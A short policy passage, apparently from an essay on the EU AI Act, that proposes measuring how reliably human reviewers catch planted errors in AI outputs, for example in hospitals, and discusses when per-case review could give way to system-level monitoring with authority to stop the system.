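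The company would also have to report how many planted errors its reviewers catch. This takes less testing than measuring a rare failure of the model, because the testers supply the errors. Suppose the law required reviewers to catch at least 80% of dangerous errors. With 100 planted errors and a pass mark of 87, a reviewer who catches 80% on average would pass less than 5% of the time, while one who catches 90% would pass about 88% of the time. A separate set of correct outputs would show how often the reviewer wrongly overrules the model.

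Reviewers may be more alert during a test than during routine work, so some planted errors would have to appear unannounced in their routine cases. A major model update could change the errors reviewers face and require a new test. Small hospitals could not afford these tests alone, but manufacturers could run the main trial and let each hospital do a smaller local check.

Such tests will sometimes show that the model does better alone than with a reviewer. A regulator could then stop requiring people to review each case and instead require them to monitor the whole system, with the authority to stop it. The AI Act allows this where oversight only has to match the risk. It does not allow it where the law requires a check on each case, as it does for remote biometric identification.
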